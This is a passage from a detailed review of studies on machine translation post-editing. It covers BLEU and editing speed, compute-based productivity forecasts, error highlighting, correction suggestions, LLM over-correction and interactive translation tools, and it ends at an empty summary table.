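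Part of the explanation is noise. For each system, a different editor handled each of the eight documents, so one slow editor on a long legal text could distort a system's average. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's fastest translator needed 2.86 seconds per word and the slowest 6.36, a far wider gap than the one between their best and worst systems. If each BLEU point cuts editing time by 3–4%, two systems two points apart should differ by 6–8%, and an experiment of this size would easily miss that. Aleš Tamchyna, a member of the Czech team, told the trade publication Slator that noise in the timings may have hidden the effect (*Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*).

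The results also depend on how much the systems differ in quality. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn deliberately weakened their systems and spaced them evenly, while most of the Czech team's were good and close together, like the commercial products a company chooses between. Merali's models spanned a more than hundredfold range of compute, and about 1,400 assisted tasks averaged out much of the variation between people. A large improvement can therefore save a noticeable amount of time even though small ones have no visible effect. A translation company would probably gain little by switching to a product with a slightly better score, but moving to a model a generation ahead is probably worthwhile.

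BLEU may also have become less useful. Like edit distance, it doesn't account for how long an error takes to find, which matters more with fluent neural drafts. More compute tends to improve everything a model does, including its accuracy and its ability to follow instructions, so a larger model could save time in ways that BLEU doesn't measure.

The three experiments also gave conflicting results on the quality of the finished text. Merali's translators earned higher grades with larger models. In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, about one edited sentence in four fell below a common industry standard with the worst system and one in nine with the best, but most of the differences between systems were not significant. In the Czech experiment, 17 other professionals reviewed the edited texts, and the seriousness of the errors they marked was not significantly related to the BLEU score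 of the system that produced the translation. These reviewers also changed the raw output of the document system very little. Tamchyna suspects that they expected finished translations and so looked less hard for mistakes.

### Compute and the 6.9% forecast

Merali used the translation trial to forecast how much AI will raise US productivity. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), labour's share of the cost of those tasks (57%), the share of that labour cost that AI saves (27%), and the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable (23%). He estimated a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years.

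Merali kept the 19.9% and the 57% and raised the other two numbers. The 27% was the average of a 14% gain among call-centre workers and a 40% gain in professional writing, both measured with early models. Merali assumed that these gains would grow with compute in the same proportions as the gains in translation. For models trained with 10³⁰ operations by 2030, this gave an average of 61.2%. Merali also raised the 23% to 100%, because LLMs cost so little to run that all the AI help in the trial cost less than a dollar. The result is 0.199 × 0.612 × 0.57, or 6.9%.

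Less than half of the forecast's rise from 0.7% to 6.9% comes from the translation trial. The assumption that using AI is always worthwhile would by itself raise the forecast to 3.1%, while better models alone would raise it only to 1.6%. The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the trial. The models tested spanned just over two tenfold increases in compute, up to around 10²⁵ operations, and the forecast adds about five more. For professional writing, this raises the time saved from 40% to 84%. An hour's work would then take less than ten minutes, leaving little time for the checking that limits any saving.

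A statement from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since weakened the forecast's main assumption, that compute drives progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Merali builds on. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forecast depends on training compute at least 10,000 times as large by 2030.

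The 12.3% is affected too, because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, and Merali attributes the whole difference between models to compute. Extra compute alone would then save less than 12.3%. Errors in the compute estimates could instead make the figure too low. If outsiders overestimated the newest models' compute by the largest factor, the true gaps between models are smaller than estimated, and each real tenfold increase in compute saved more time than Merali calculated. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the result, because the ratios between models would stay the same.

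Compute may grow much more slowly than Merali forecast while models keep improving quickly. Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold and proposes 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, using public estimates of compute that Kaplan's statement now puts in doubt. At sixfold a year, developers would gain the equivalent of ten times the compute about every 15 months without buying more hardware. Kaplan's statement therefore shows that a forecast of compute is a poor guide to how good the models will be, and so to how much time they will save, but it doesn't show that 6.9% is too high.

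### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second trial, Merali (2025) compared models by release date as well as by compute. The paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, has the same main title as the first. Release date reflects the combined effect of better algorithms and larger models. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them recruited through the research site Prolific after a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. Each did a task from their own profession, such as interpreting the results of a marketing test or correcting a junior colleague's report on investing in Greece. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7. Merali again randomly assigned participants to work unaided or with one of 13 LLMs, which they used through a text-only chat window.

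Workers took 8% less time for each year newer their model was. Merali attributes 56% of this to compute and 44% to algorithms. The share for algorithms is smaller than Kaplan's statement suggests, but the split is very uncertain. Among people who used AI, a tenfold rise in compute cut the time taken by about 6%, with an interval from 16% less time to 6% more. The 8% estimate includes the unaided workers and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the apparent gain from newer models may come from having any model at all.

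Average time fell by only 6%, from 1,600 seconds to 1,499, and the change was not statistically significant. Merali instead emphasises that base earnings per minute rose by 81%. That figure divides the gain by the regression's starting value of 69 cents, although the unaided workers averaged 98 cents. Comparing the averages directly gives a rise of 50%. Even that is far more than a 6% cut in average time would produce, because an average of pay per minute gives the most weight to the people who finished fastest, just as an average of words per hour does.

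Quality also followed a different pattern from the translation trial. On analysis and writing tasks, unaided workers averaged 3.52 out of 7 and assisted workers 4.34. The models' own answers, which Merali had graded separately, improved by about half a point with each tenfold rise in compute, and the best scored above 6. Yet assisted workers stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved on the weakest models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. With the strongest models, they therefore did better than unaided workers but worse than the models alone, a result called augmentation without complementarity. Translators did better with larger models, perhaps because a machine draft is already a complete translation, so an editor can keep its quality by leaving good sentences alone.

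Newer models also helped less on tasks that needed other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% a year, which was not distinguishable from zero, compared with 10.7% on analysis and writing. The chat window could not operate other programs, but models now do so routinely, so this difference is probably out of date.

Merali uses the second trial to forecast a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. Merali starts from the 81% and assumes that tasks take 8% less time each year for five years. That would make assisted workers 2.75 times as productive as unaided ones, a gain of 175%. The forecast is then 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

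But Acemoglu's formula uses the share of labour cost that AI saves, which cannot exceed 100%, while 175% is a rise in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task. With 64% in place of 175%, the formula gives about 7%. This almost equals the first forecast by coincidence, since the two start from different trials and project different trends.

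## Marking likely errors in the draft

A better model produces a better draft, but someone still has to find the mistakes in it. Software developers highlight likely errors to shorten that search. In principle, highlights could also reduce checking time, which limits how much time a machine draft saves, if translators trusted the unhighlighted words enough to read them faster.

### How software finds suspect words

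One method is to train a model on errors that people have marked. A widely used example is xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023). It takes in the source sentence and the translation together, scores the translation as a whole, and labels the words that are probably wrong, with a severity for each. Training a model this way requires a lot of human marking. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025) that prompting an LLM to find the errors is often expensive too.

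A simpler method uses the translation model's own uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so software could highlight the improbable ones. But a word can be improbable because several synonyms would fit, and a wrong word can have a high probability.

*Monte Carlo dropout* tests how stable each word's probability is. Dropout means switching off a random part of the network, which developers normally do only during training. If they leave dropout on and run the same sentence through the model ten times, each word gets ten different probabilities. A word that stays near 0.8 is probably safe, while one that swings between 0.1 and 0.7 is suspect. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, used dropout to judge whole sentences. They also had the model translate the same sentence several times with dropout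 on and measured how much the wording varied.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti and colleagues compared these methods with the judgement of professionals. Three translators per language edited the machine's drafts, and the researchers measured how well each method picked out the words the translators agreed on changing. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a method ranks the changed words above the unchanged ones. Variation across ten dropout runs scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, ahead of xCOMET (0.16 and 0.19) and raw probabilities (0.10 and 0.09). Individual translators averaged 0.53 and 0.55, although each translator's own edits had helped form the consensus used for scoring.

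The same three translators supplied *oracle highlights*, which represent the best that software might one day produce. These highlights marked a word as a minor error if two of the three translators had changed it, and as a major error if all three had.

### When highlights save time

Suppose a useful highlight saves the editor *s* seconds and a false alarm costs *c* seconds (here *c* is not the checking time from the earlier formula). If a share *u* of the highlights are useful, the average highlight saves

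*us* − (1 − *u*)*c*

seconds, which is more than zero only when *u* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *s*).

If a useful highlight saves 6 seconds of searching and a false alarm adds 3 seconds of rereading, highlights save time only when more than a third of them are useful. With 30 highlights, a translator would save 45 seconds overall if 15 were useful, but lose 36 seconds if only 6 were.

The share of highlights that must be useful for highlighting to save time depends on the text. If a false alarm on the name of an enzyme sends the editor to a dictionary for 20 seconds, that share must be more than 77%.

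A high share of useful highlights is harder to reach as drafts improve. In a 1,000-word draft with 100 wrong words, software that catches 80% of the wrong words and falsely highlights 10% of the right ones would highlight 80 wrong words and 90 correct ones, so 47% of its highlights would be useful. If a better model left only 20 wrong words, the same software would highlight 16 of them and 98 correct words, and the useful share would drop to 14%.

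The rule doesn't cover errors that have no highlight. An editor who relies on the highlights may skim the rest of the draft, saving time but missing errors, so a test of highlights has to measure quality as well as speed.

### Flags for sentences and the 80% threshold

Early experiments flagged whole sentences. In *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2015), four professional translators edited a machine translation of a software manual from English into Italian. A green flag meant that editing the draft should be faster than translating from scratch, and a red flag meant the opposite. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each translator on 542 sentences that translator had already edited. They put coloured flags on half of another 847 sentences and neutral grey flags on the rest.

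Editing took 8.1 seconds per word with coloured flags and 9.6 with grey ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because the four translators' averages ranged from 2.3 to 13.8 seconds. When Turchi and colleagues adjusted for each person's usual speed and compared timings of the same sentence with and without colours, the coloured version was faster in 51.7% of pairs, which was significant but close to the 50% expected by chance. The predictors were right about 80% of the time. Better ones would not have helped much, because even among sentences with correct flags, the coloured version was faster in at most about 56% of pairs, and only for sentences of medium length.

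Two studies from 2017 did not settle whether marking likely errors helps translators. Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan, in *Questing for Quality Estimation A User Study*, found that traffic-light colours made post-editing more efficient when the colours were accurate. Teixeira and O’Brien, in *The Impact of MT Quality Estimation on Post-Editing Effort*, showed 20 professionals a percentage score for each sentence. Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, conclude from that study that a percentage is not enough and that translators also need to see which words are in doubt.

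Shenoy and colleagues then asked how accurate word highlights must be. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of highlights that are right with the share of errors that get a highlight. The best software of the time reached about 60–63%. To simulate more accurate software, they took the correct labels and flipped some, most often on nouns, where a real system made the most mistakes. Sixteen professionals and one student each edited 32 English–German sentences from Wikipedia, with highlights from a real system (63.5%) and simulated highlights at 75%, 85% and 95%.

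| Accuracy of highlights (F1) | Average helpfulness rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| 63.5% (real software) | 1.5 |
| 75% (simulated) | 3.25 |
| 85% (simulated) | 7 |
| 95% (simulated) | 8 |

Editing was also faster with more accurate highlights, though not significantly faster at 95% than at 85%. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 of at least 80% to help.

The experiment can't establish that 80% threshold. Nobody edited without highlights, so it shows only that good highlights are better than bad ones, and even the 95% version may have been slower than plain post-editing. The 80% figure lies between two tested levels, at the point where the ratings change from unhelpful to helpful. The quality result is weaker still, because Shenoy and colleagues judged each translation by its closeness to a single reference, and they acknowledge that highlights pointing towards a reference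 will naturally lead editors to it.

### The *QE4PE* experiment

Sarti and colleagues included the missing comparison. Their experiment involved 42 professionals, 21 for each language. Six had supplied the oracle highlights, 24 did the main editing and 12 graded the results. The editors corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch, drafted by NLLB, a freely available translation model. The texts came to about 6,800 words, half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts. Each editor worked with no highlights, oracle highlights, xCOMET highlights, or highlights based on NLLB's own uncertainty. Each condition had three editors per language, one each from the fast, average and slow groups in the warm-up task.

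The researchers deliberately left translation memory, a glossary and a spellchecker out of the editing program. Highlights had two levels of severity, and each highlight disappeared once the editor changed the word. The researchers also used xCOMET to help choose the texts, so that every document contained between 3 and 20 suspected errors.

No kind of highlight, including oracle highlights, made editors consistently faster. Editors who were fast in the warm-up stayed fast and slow ones stayed slow, regardless of highlighting. The few exceptionally fast performances were all by Dutch translators, and almost all came from people with oracle highlights or no highlights, so poorer highlights may have held fast editors back.

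The type of text mattered more. After the main task, all 24 edited a few more texts without highlights, which gave each person a baseline. Two thirds of those who had worked with highlights had been slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds had been faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlight on a medical term can set off a slow terminology check, whereas an awkward phrase in a Reddit comment is quick to fix. In terms of the break-even rule, false alarms take up more time in biomedical texts. But the baseline texts were different from the main ones, and the biomedical part was only two abstracts totalling 257 words, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

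The difference between languages is also unclear. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights significantly sped up the Italian editors and made little difference to the Dutch ones. Yet in their statistical model of editing time, the terms for Italian editors with highlights are all positive, which points to slower work. Slower work would also fit the amount of editing, since the Italian editors changed 5% of the characters in the drafts without highlights and 12–16% with them. Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9–11% with them.

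The researchers think cultural factors may explain why the two groups reacted so differently. But each group had only three people, so the three Italians without highlights may just happen to edit less than most translators.

In every condition, editors were at least twice as likely to change highlighted text as other text. This could mean that the highlights were accurate, or that editors feel obliged to change whatever is coloured. To separate the two, the researchers compared each set of highlights with the changes made by editors who worked without highlights. The Italian editors in this group were six times as likely to change text that the oracle highlights covered as text they did not. The ratio was 3.5 for xCOMET's highlights, 2.75 for those based on the translation model's own uncertainty and 1.2 for highlights placed at random. The Dutch ratios were lower, between 1.8 and 2.6, but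 also above chance. So the highlights did mark real problems, and xCOMET's special training gave it no significant advantage over the uncertainty method.

Graders gave nearly the same 0–100 quality scores to translations from all four conditions, except that editors without highlights did somewhat worse on social media posts. The conditions differed more in the number of errors graders counted in a random sample of 148 passages. The table gives the average number of major and minor errors left per editor, and the share of the 13 planted errors that editors corrected across both languages.

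| Condition | Italian (major / minor) | Dutch (major / minor) | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | 55 / 95 | 39 / 95 | – |
| No highlights | 19 / 79 | 24 / 77 | 44% |
| Oracle | 6 / 38 | 32 / 88 | 63% |
| xCOMET | 28 / 71 | 30 / 104 | 60% |
| Model's own uncertainty | 42 / 77 | 18 / 66 | 60% |

Oracle highlights look very helpful in Italian and slightly harmful in Dutch, while uncertainty highlights show the reverse. Nothing about the highlights plausibly explains this pattern, so it probably reflects which three people were in each group. In the two languages combined, editors with software highlights left more major errors (58 with xCOMET, 60 with uncertainty) than editors with no highlights (43).

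The planted errors give a more consistent result. All three groups with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of them than the group without. This measure depends little on the graders, so it is the best evidence that highlights improve the work. Three of the planted errors were wrong acronyms that no editor without highlights corrected, while between a quarter and a little over half of the editors with highlights did.

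The gain was still modest. The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but editors left 40% of them uncorrected. In one medical abstract, the researchers had deleted the "no" from "no significant differences". Half of the editors without highlights restored it, but only a third of those who saw the passage highlighted by the uncertainty method did.

One result suggests that editors relied too much on the colours. xCOMET missed a planted addition in both languages. All six editors without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with xCOMET did. But xCOMET's users did slightly better than the editors without highlights on the other planted errors it missed in both languages, so this one result may be due to chance.

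Of the 18 editors who had highlights, only two agreed that the highlights made them faster, and three agreed that the highlights helped them spot errors they would otherwise have missed. Some described the colours as "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others noticed that the software had missed errors and went back to checking every sentence themselves. On average, editors rated the oracle and uncertainty highlights equally accurate, at 2.8 out of 5.

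### Inaccurate highlights or the wrong kind of help

Highlights may fail because they are still too inaccurate, as Shenoy and colleagues believe. If so, developers only need to improve the software. But if even accurate highlights don't suit the way editors work, better software will help little.

The oracle result favours the second explanation, at least for speed. Highlights based on agreement among professionals were much better than any the tested software produced, yet they did not make editors reliably faster. However, only six people worked with oracle highlights, and editors' speeds differ so much that the study could easily have missed a saving of about 10%. Turchi and colleagues, using a different method, also found that even correct sentence flags saved little time.

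Oracle highlights are also less accurate than the name suggests. They covered only 17 of the 26 planted errors (13 in each language), because at most one of the three translators who supplied them had changed the other nine. Other professionals who edited with these highlights changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch. These percentages understate the agreement, because changing *traduttore* to its feminine form *traduttrice* alters only the ending of a highlighted word. Even so, professionals clearly disagree a good deal about what needs correcting. Software may be unable to predict an editor's changes with an F1 of 80%, because other translators don't reach that either. Software that highlighted only unmistakable errors, such as a wrong dose, would avoid this problem, but *QE4PE* did not test it.

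Even correct highlights help editors little, partly for practical reasons. Editors are responsible for the whole text, so they must read the unhighlighted words too, and the checking time hardly falls. A highlight shows them where to look but not what is wrong, so they still have to diagnose the fault and think of a better wording. Sarti and colleagues therefore propose combining highlights with suggested edits, and a 2026 experiment in Leiden tested highlights as well as ready-made corrections.

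## Suggesting ready-made corrections

A correction suggestion adds a replacement wording to a highlight, so the editor can repair the passage with one click. It also gives the editor more to read, and a bad suggestion takes as long to read as a good one.

Suppose that judging a suggestion takes *r* seconds, and that repairing a passage without one takes *f* seconds. If a share *a* of the suggestions replace a repair that the editor would otherwise have made, the average suggestion saves

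*af* − *r*

seconds. If *f* is 10 seconds and *r* is 4, suggestions save time only when more than 40% of them replace a repair. A suggestion that merely improves on an acceptable phrase replaces nothing. The editor may like it and accept it, but it still adds four seconds to the job.

### The Leiden experiment

Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, tested corrections with eight professional English-to-Dutch translators. All were full-time freelancers, with a median of more than ten years' experience. Each edited the same eight texts of about 200 words, four news texts and four biomedical abstracts. They were told to make the fewest changes that would make the draft publishable, without long polishing or research.

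The drafts came from xTower, an LLM that can both translate and correct translations. The researchers ran xCOMET, the error-marking model described above, on these drafts. They then gave the drafts and xCOMET's marks back to xTower, which explained the errors and wrote a corrected version. Finally, they highlighted every difference between the draft and the corrected version, whether or not xCOMET had marked it.

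This produced four ways of working:

- plain post-editing
- post-editing with xCOMET's highlights
- post-editing with xTower's highlights
- post-editing with xTower's highlights and corrections, which appeared when the editor moved the mouse over a highlight

In one draft, "How to find out if you're flying on a Boeing?" was translated into Dutch as "Hoe kunt u ontdekken of u vliegt in een Boeing?" The verb *ontdekken* means "discover", and xTower suggested *erachter komen*, "find out". The suggestion is more natural, but a reader would have understood the draft, so a careful editor could accept or reject it.

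Each translator edited two texts in each way, and the researchers rotated the texts between conditions. They timed each text from opening the file to saving it, so the times include reading and any searches outside the program. One translator with 12 years' experience graded all the results.

### Speed, quality and opinions

Average speed was nearly the same in all four conditions, at about 1.7 source characters per second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant for speed (p = 0.53) or quality (p = 0.65). Editing raised the average quality score from the 60s to 84 for news and from the low 70s to 87 for biomedical texts.

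The average was flat, but individual translators differed widely. One slowed down considerably with xTower's highlights, while another sped up a great deal with both the highlights and the corrections.

In the assisted conditions, editors also had to clear any leftover highlights from each sentence before moving on, which plain post-editing did not require. Three of the eight editors said highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to find and delete wrong ones. A commercial program could clear the marks automatically, so the experiment may slightly understate how much highlights and corrections can speed up editing.

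The translators' opinions of the corrections were much more favourable than the timings. Six of the eight thought corrections had made them faster, and seven thought corrections had improved the translation, with one putting the improvement at 60–70% or more. Only two thought highlights alone had made them faster, and four thought highlights had improved quality. On a five-point scale of usefulness, corrections averaged 4.1, xTower's highlights 3.4 and xCOMET's highlights 2.7. Some translators compared the corrections to a backup system or a sparring partner. Van Tellingen and colleagues suggest that a wrong highlight is distracting on its own but looks like a matter of taste when it comes with a suggested wording.

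Translators' opinions about accuracy were no more reliable. They did not know which software had made the highlights, and they rated xTower's significantly more accurate than xCOMET's. But xTower's highlights matched the edits translators made without help less closely, with an average precision of 0.09 against 0.18 for xCOMET's. In a trial run on data from Sarti and colleagues, xTower's highlights had matched better. Only two people edited each text without help, so neither result settles which highlights are more accurate.

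### Planted errors

The results for the planted errors differed from the timings and quality scores. Before creating the highlights, the researchers planted two serious errors in each draft, such as reversed negations, mistranslations or omissions. Eight translators each edited two texts per condition, so there were 32 chances per condition to fix a planted error.

| Condition | Share fixed | Errors fixed out of 32 |
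|---|---|---|
| Plain post-editing | 62.5% | 20 |
| xCOMET highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights and corrections | 84.4% | 27 |

The counts in the table above fit the paper's percentages and the study design, but the paper also prints other counts, as high as 125, that fit neither.

If the 32 chances were independent, a gap as wide as the one between 20 and 29 would arise by luck about once in 60 comparisons, and the gap between 20 and 27 about once in 11. These odds are approximate because the same people and errors recur. The difference between 29 and 27 is too small to show that corrections work less well than highlights alone.

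Most translators did not notice this benefit. Five of the eight said highlights made no difference to the errors they found, while seven said corrections helped them find errors.

The 90.6% is higher than real software would achieve. xCOMET had detected only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, and the researchers marked the rest by hand, because they wanted to know whether a mark helps once it is there. A rough estimate for xCOMET on its own assumes that editors fix marked errors at the rate in the experiment and unmarked ones at the plain rate:

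11/16 × 90.6% + 5/16 × 62.5% = 82%

That is about 19 percentage points better than plain post-editing, instead of 28. Sarti and colleagues, who did not mark the errors their software missed, found gains of 16 to 19 points. The same calculation for xTower's corrections, with 10 errors detected and 84.4% of them fixed, gives 76%.

The estimate assumes that editors read the unmarked text as carefully as they would without highlights. If they relied on the highlights and caught none of the unmarked errors, they would still fix 62% of all errors (11/16 × 90.6%), the same as with plain post-editing. But with suggested corrections, they would have to catch about a quarter of the unmarked errors to do as well.

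Two features of the design may still make highlights look better than they are. The researchers tagged the marks they added by hand as major errors, which the program shows in orange, while xTower's marks were all yellow. Six of the 16 planted errors would therefore have stood out in the texts with xTower's marks. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the errors a good translation system makes.

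### What eight people can show

An experiment with eight people can detect only large effects, so the lack of a significant difference in speed does not show that corrections save no time.

Every translator worked in every condition, so the comparison uses eight differences, one per translator, between working with and without corrections. The *power* of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With eight people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, this comparison reaches 80% power only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the individual differences.

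Suppose corrections reduce translators' time by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between individuals. An experiment with eight translators would then detect the saving less than a quarter of the time. The average saving would have to be about 23% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% saving that reliably would take about 34 translators.

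The Leiden result is therefore good evidence against a large time saving for most translators, such as the 40% that machine drafts brought at Terribile's company. It provides little evidence for or against a saving or loss of 10%, either of which would matter to a freelancer who charges by the word.

The evidence on quality is even weaker because it also depends on one grader. Scores for individual edited sentences had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

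The translators also had little time to get used to the tool, so the timings describe a first encounter with corrections. After a preparatory session, each translator edited only about 400 words with corrections, which is about 25 minutes of work at the average speed. Universiteit Leiden's project page for *Smarter edits* also lists a second study, with student translators, which could show whether less experienced people use the suggestions differently.

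### Why editors refuse half the suggestions

Editors accepted 49% of the corrections on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. They accepted 60% in biomedical texts and 37% in news, but this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the illustrative times above, a 60% rate would save two seconds per suggestion and a 37% rate would lose a fraction of a second. These estimates assume the most favourable case, in which every accepted suggestion replaced a repair.

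A suggestion that translators refused was not necessarily wrong. Van Tellingen and colleagues note that xTower also proposed changes that were a matter of preference. The translators did not think these were necessary, and their instructions were to make as few changes as possible.

LLMs produce many such changes because they tend to revise a text broadly. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then revise their own translations. When the models revised sentence by sentence, they typically changed 25–40% of the words. Professional translators then graded more than a million words of output from four of the models. When the models were given a simple instruction to improve the translation, their revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. GPT-5.2's score for style and terminology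 rose by 6.5 points, while its accuracy score fell by 1.2.

In a separate test, translators compared one model's first drafts with its revisions without knowing which was which. When they preferred one for fluency, it was the revision 97.5% of the time. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 37 of 40 translations into Spanish but only 14 of 27 into German, which is about what chance would give.

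Tan and colleagues also tested whether the models concentrated their revisions on doubtful words, as an editor might. For 43,631 words, they compared how confident the model had been when it first wrote the words it later changed and the words it kept. The model had been less confident in a randomly chosen changed word than in a randomly chosen unchanged one 50.3% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected if confidence made no difference. This is weaker evidence than the human grading, because a model's confidence is a poor guide to where its errors are.

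They think a model pulls a draft towards the wording it would have chosen itself. The quality of the correction then depends heavily on which model makes it. When the strong DeepSeek-V3 revised translations by the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, an automatic quality score rose by 18 points out of 100 in the first round. When the small model revised its own translations, the score rose by 0.3 points, and when it revised DeepSeek-V3's, the score fell by about ten.

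In the Leiden experiment, xTower, which is about the same size as the small Qwen model, corrected its own drafts. Unlike Tan and colleagues' models, it had xCOMET's marks to guide it. Even so, a much stronger model would probably have offered better corrections, and editors might have accepted more of them.

Researchers call unnecessary changes over-correction and have ways to reduce it. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, fed word-level quality estimates into the correcting model while it generated text. This modestly reduced the edit rate between its output and the reference translation, by 0.65 points for German, 1.86 for Hindi and 1.44 for Marathi.

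LLMs do not always over-correct. *LangMark* (2025) presents a collection of machine translations with corrections by professional linguists. It also reports a test in which several LLMs were given 20 examples of such corrections before editing. Even the models that changed the most made fewer changes than the linguists. A tool that learned from a translator's own past edits might therefore offer fewer suggestions and have more of them accepted.

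### Explained, bundled and interactive suggestions

Other tools offer suggestions in different ways, and some researchers have measured larger savings with them than the Leiden group did. How to interpret those savings depends on what the translators in the comparison group had to work with.

*Intellingo* (Coppers, Van den Bergh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explaining suggestions helps translators. The team built a program that offered a machine translation, similar sentences from a translation memory, alternative words and automatic completion. One version also showed where each suggestion came from and how often earlier translations had used it. Twenty-six professionals translated 15 sentences from a medicine leaflet from English into Dutch with each version. They took 72.5 seconds per sentence with the explanations and 71.3 without, but the difference was not significant.

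More of these translators thought the version without explanations had helped them improve quality, even though both versions offered the same suggestions. One thought the translation-memory matches were worse in the version with explanations, perhaps because it displayed their low match percentages. The *Intellingo* experiment can't support the claim that suggestions raise productivity, since both versions had suggestions and neither was significantly faster, but Van Tellingen and colleagues cite it among their evidence for that claim.

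The comparison in *IntelliCAT* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) was closer to the Leiden one. Nine people with degrees or courses in German translated short English documents in a word processor, from a plain machine draft, and from a draft with highlights, suggested alternatives and automatic formatting. The full set of features cut the time by 19%, from 688 seconds with the plain draft to 556.

The time saved may have little to do with the suggestions. Each document contained about 20 pieces of formatting, such as bold type or footnotes, which users of the plain draft had to transfer by hand. The full program saved 132 seconds per document, or less than seven seconds for each piece of formatting, so automatic formatting alone could account for the whole saving. Lee and colleagues did not grade the participants' translations.

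In interactive post-editing, the program proposes the next word or words as the translator writes. The translator accepts them with a key or types something else, and the program then rewrites its proposal for the rest of the sentence to fit. One Leiden translator complained that a correction did not adapt to the words around it, a problem interactive tools are designed to avoid.

The early results were poor. Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation*, reports that simulations suggested the TransType system could cut keystrokes by up to 66%. But translators who used it were up to 35% less productive than when they typed unaided, though they believed they were faster. In a 2009 experiment, plain post-editing was 39% faster than interactive post-editing. A study lasting several weeks, published in 2017, found interactive post-editing 2% more productive on average.

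Briva-Iglesias then tested Lilt, a modern system. Eleven professional English–Spanish translators with one to four years' experience worked on legal contracts in 45-minute sessions over two weeks. Ten sessions were interactive and three used plain post-editing. The comparison uses only the three days when translators did both.

On those days the translators averaged 1,579 words per hour with interactive post-editing and 1,359 with plain post-editing, a statistically significant gain of 16%, or about 14% less time per word. Quality hardly differed. On a four-point scale, interactive post-editing scored 3.89 for fluency and 3.76 for accuracy, compared with 3.87 and 3.74 for plain post-editing.

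The interactive mode's advantage grew with practice. Interactive speed rose from 1,317 words per hour in the first session to nearly 1,800 in the tenth, while plain post-editing speed stayed flat. If the translators had just become quicker at contracts, both speeds should have risen. They practiced the interactive mode far more during the study, but it was also new to them, while all of them had post-edited before. This suggests that a test as short as Leiden's could miss a benefit that appears only after several hours of use.

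Translators also enjoyed interactive work more, rating it 1.24 against 0.72 on a scale from −3 to 3, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with speed or quality. Speeds varied widely between translators, with a standard deviation of more than 900 words per hour. All the evidence comes from one language pair, one kind of text and one program.

*CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. It tests a program with seven LLM agents, each of which checks one aspect of a translation, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and suggests changes. The program stores the translator's edits and, in later suggestions, gives more weight to those that seemed to take the most effort. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators revised drafts by GPT-5.3, sometimes with the program and sometimes with GPT-5.3 in an ordinary chat window.

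Translators took 33.8% less time with *CHORUS* (confidence interval 23% to 43%). Their translations also scored higher on automatic measures, with BLEU rising from 34.9 to 38.0, and they reported a lower mental workload.

These gains are relative to a chat window, where translators had to write their own requests, compare long answers and carry changes back into the text. No translator worked from the draft alone, so the experiment can't show whether *CHORUS* beats plain post-editing. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the whole workflow rather than to the agents alone. Their timer excluded idle periods, so it may have missed some of the time translators spent reading suggestions. The rise of three BLEU points is only indirect evidence of better quality.

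| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Measured time | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
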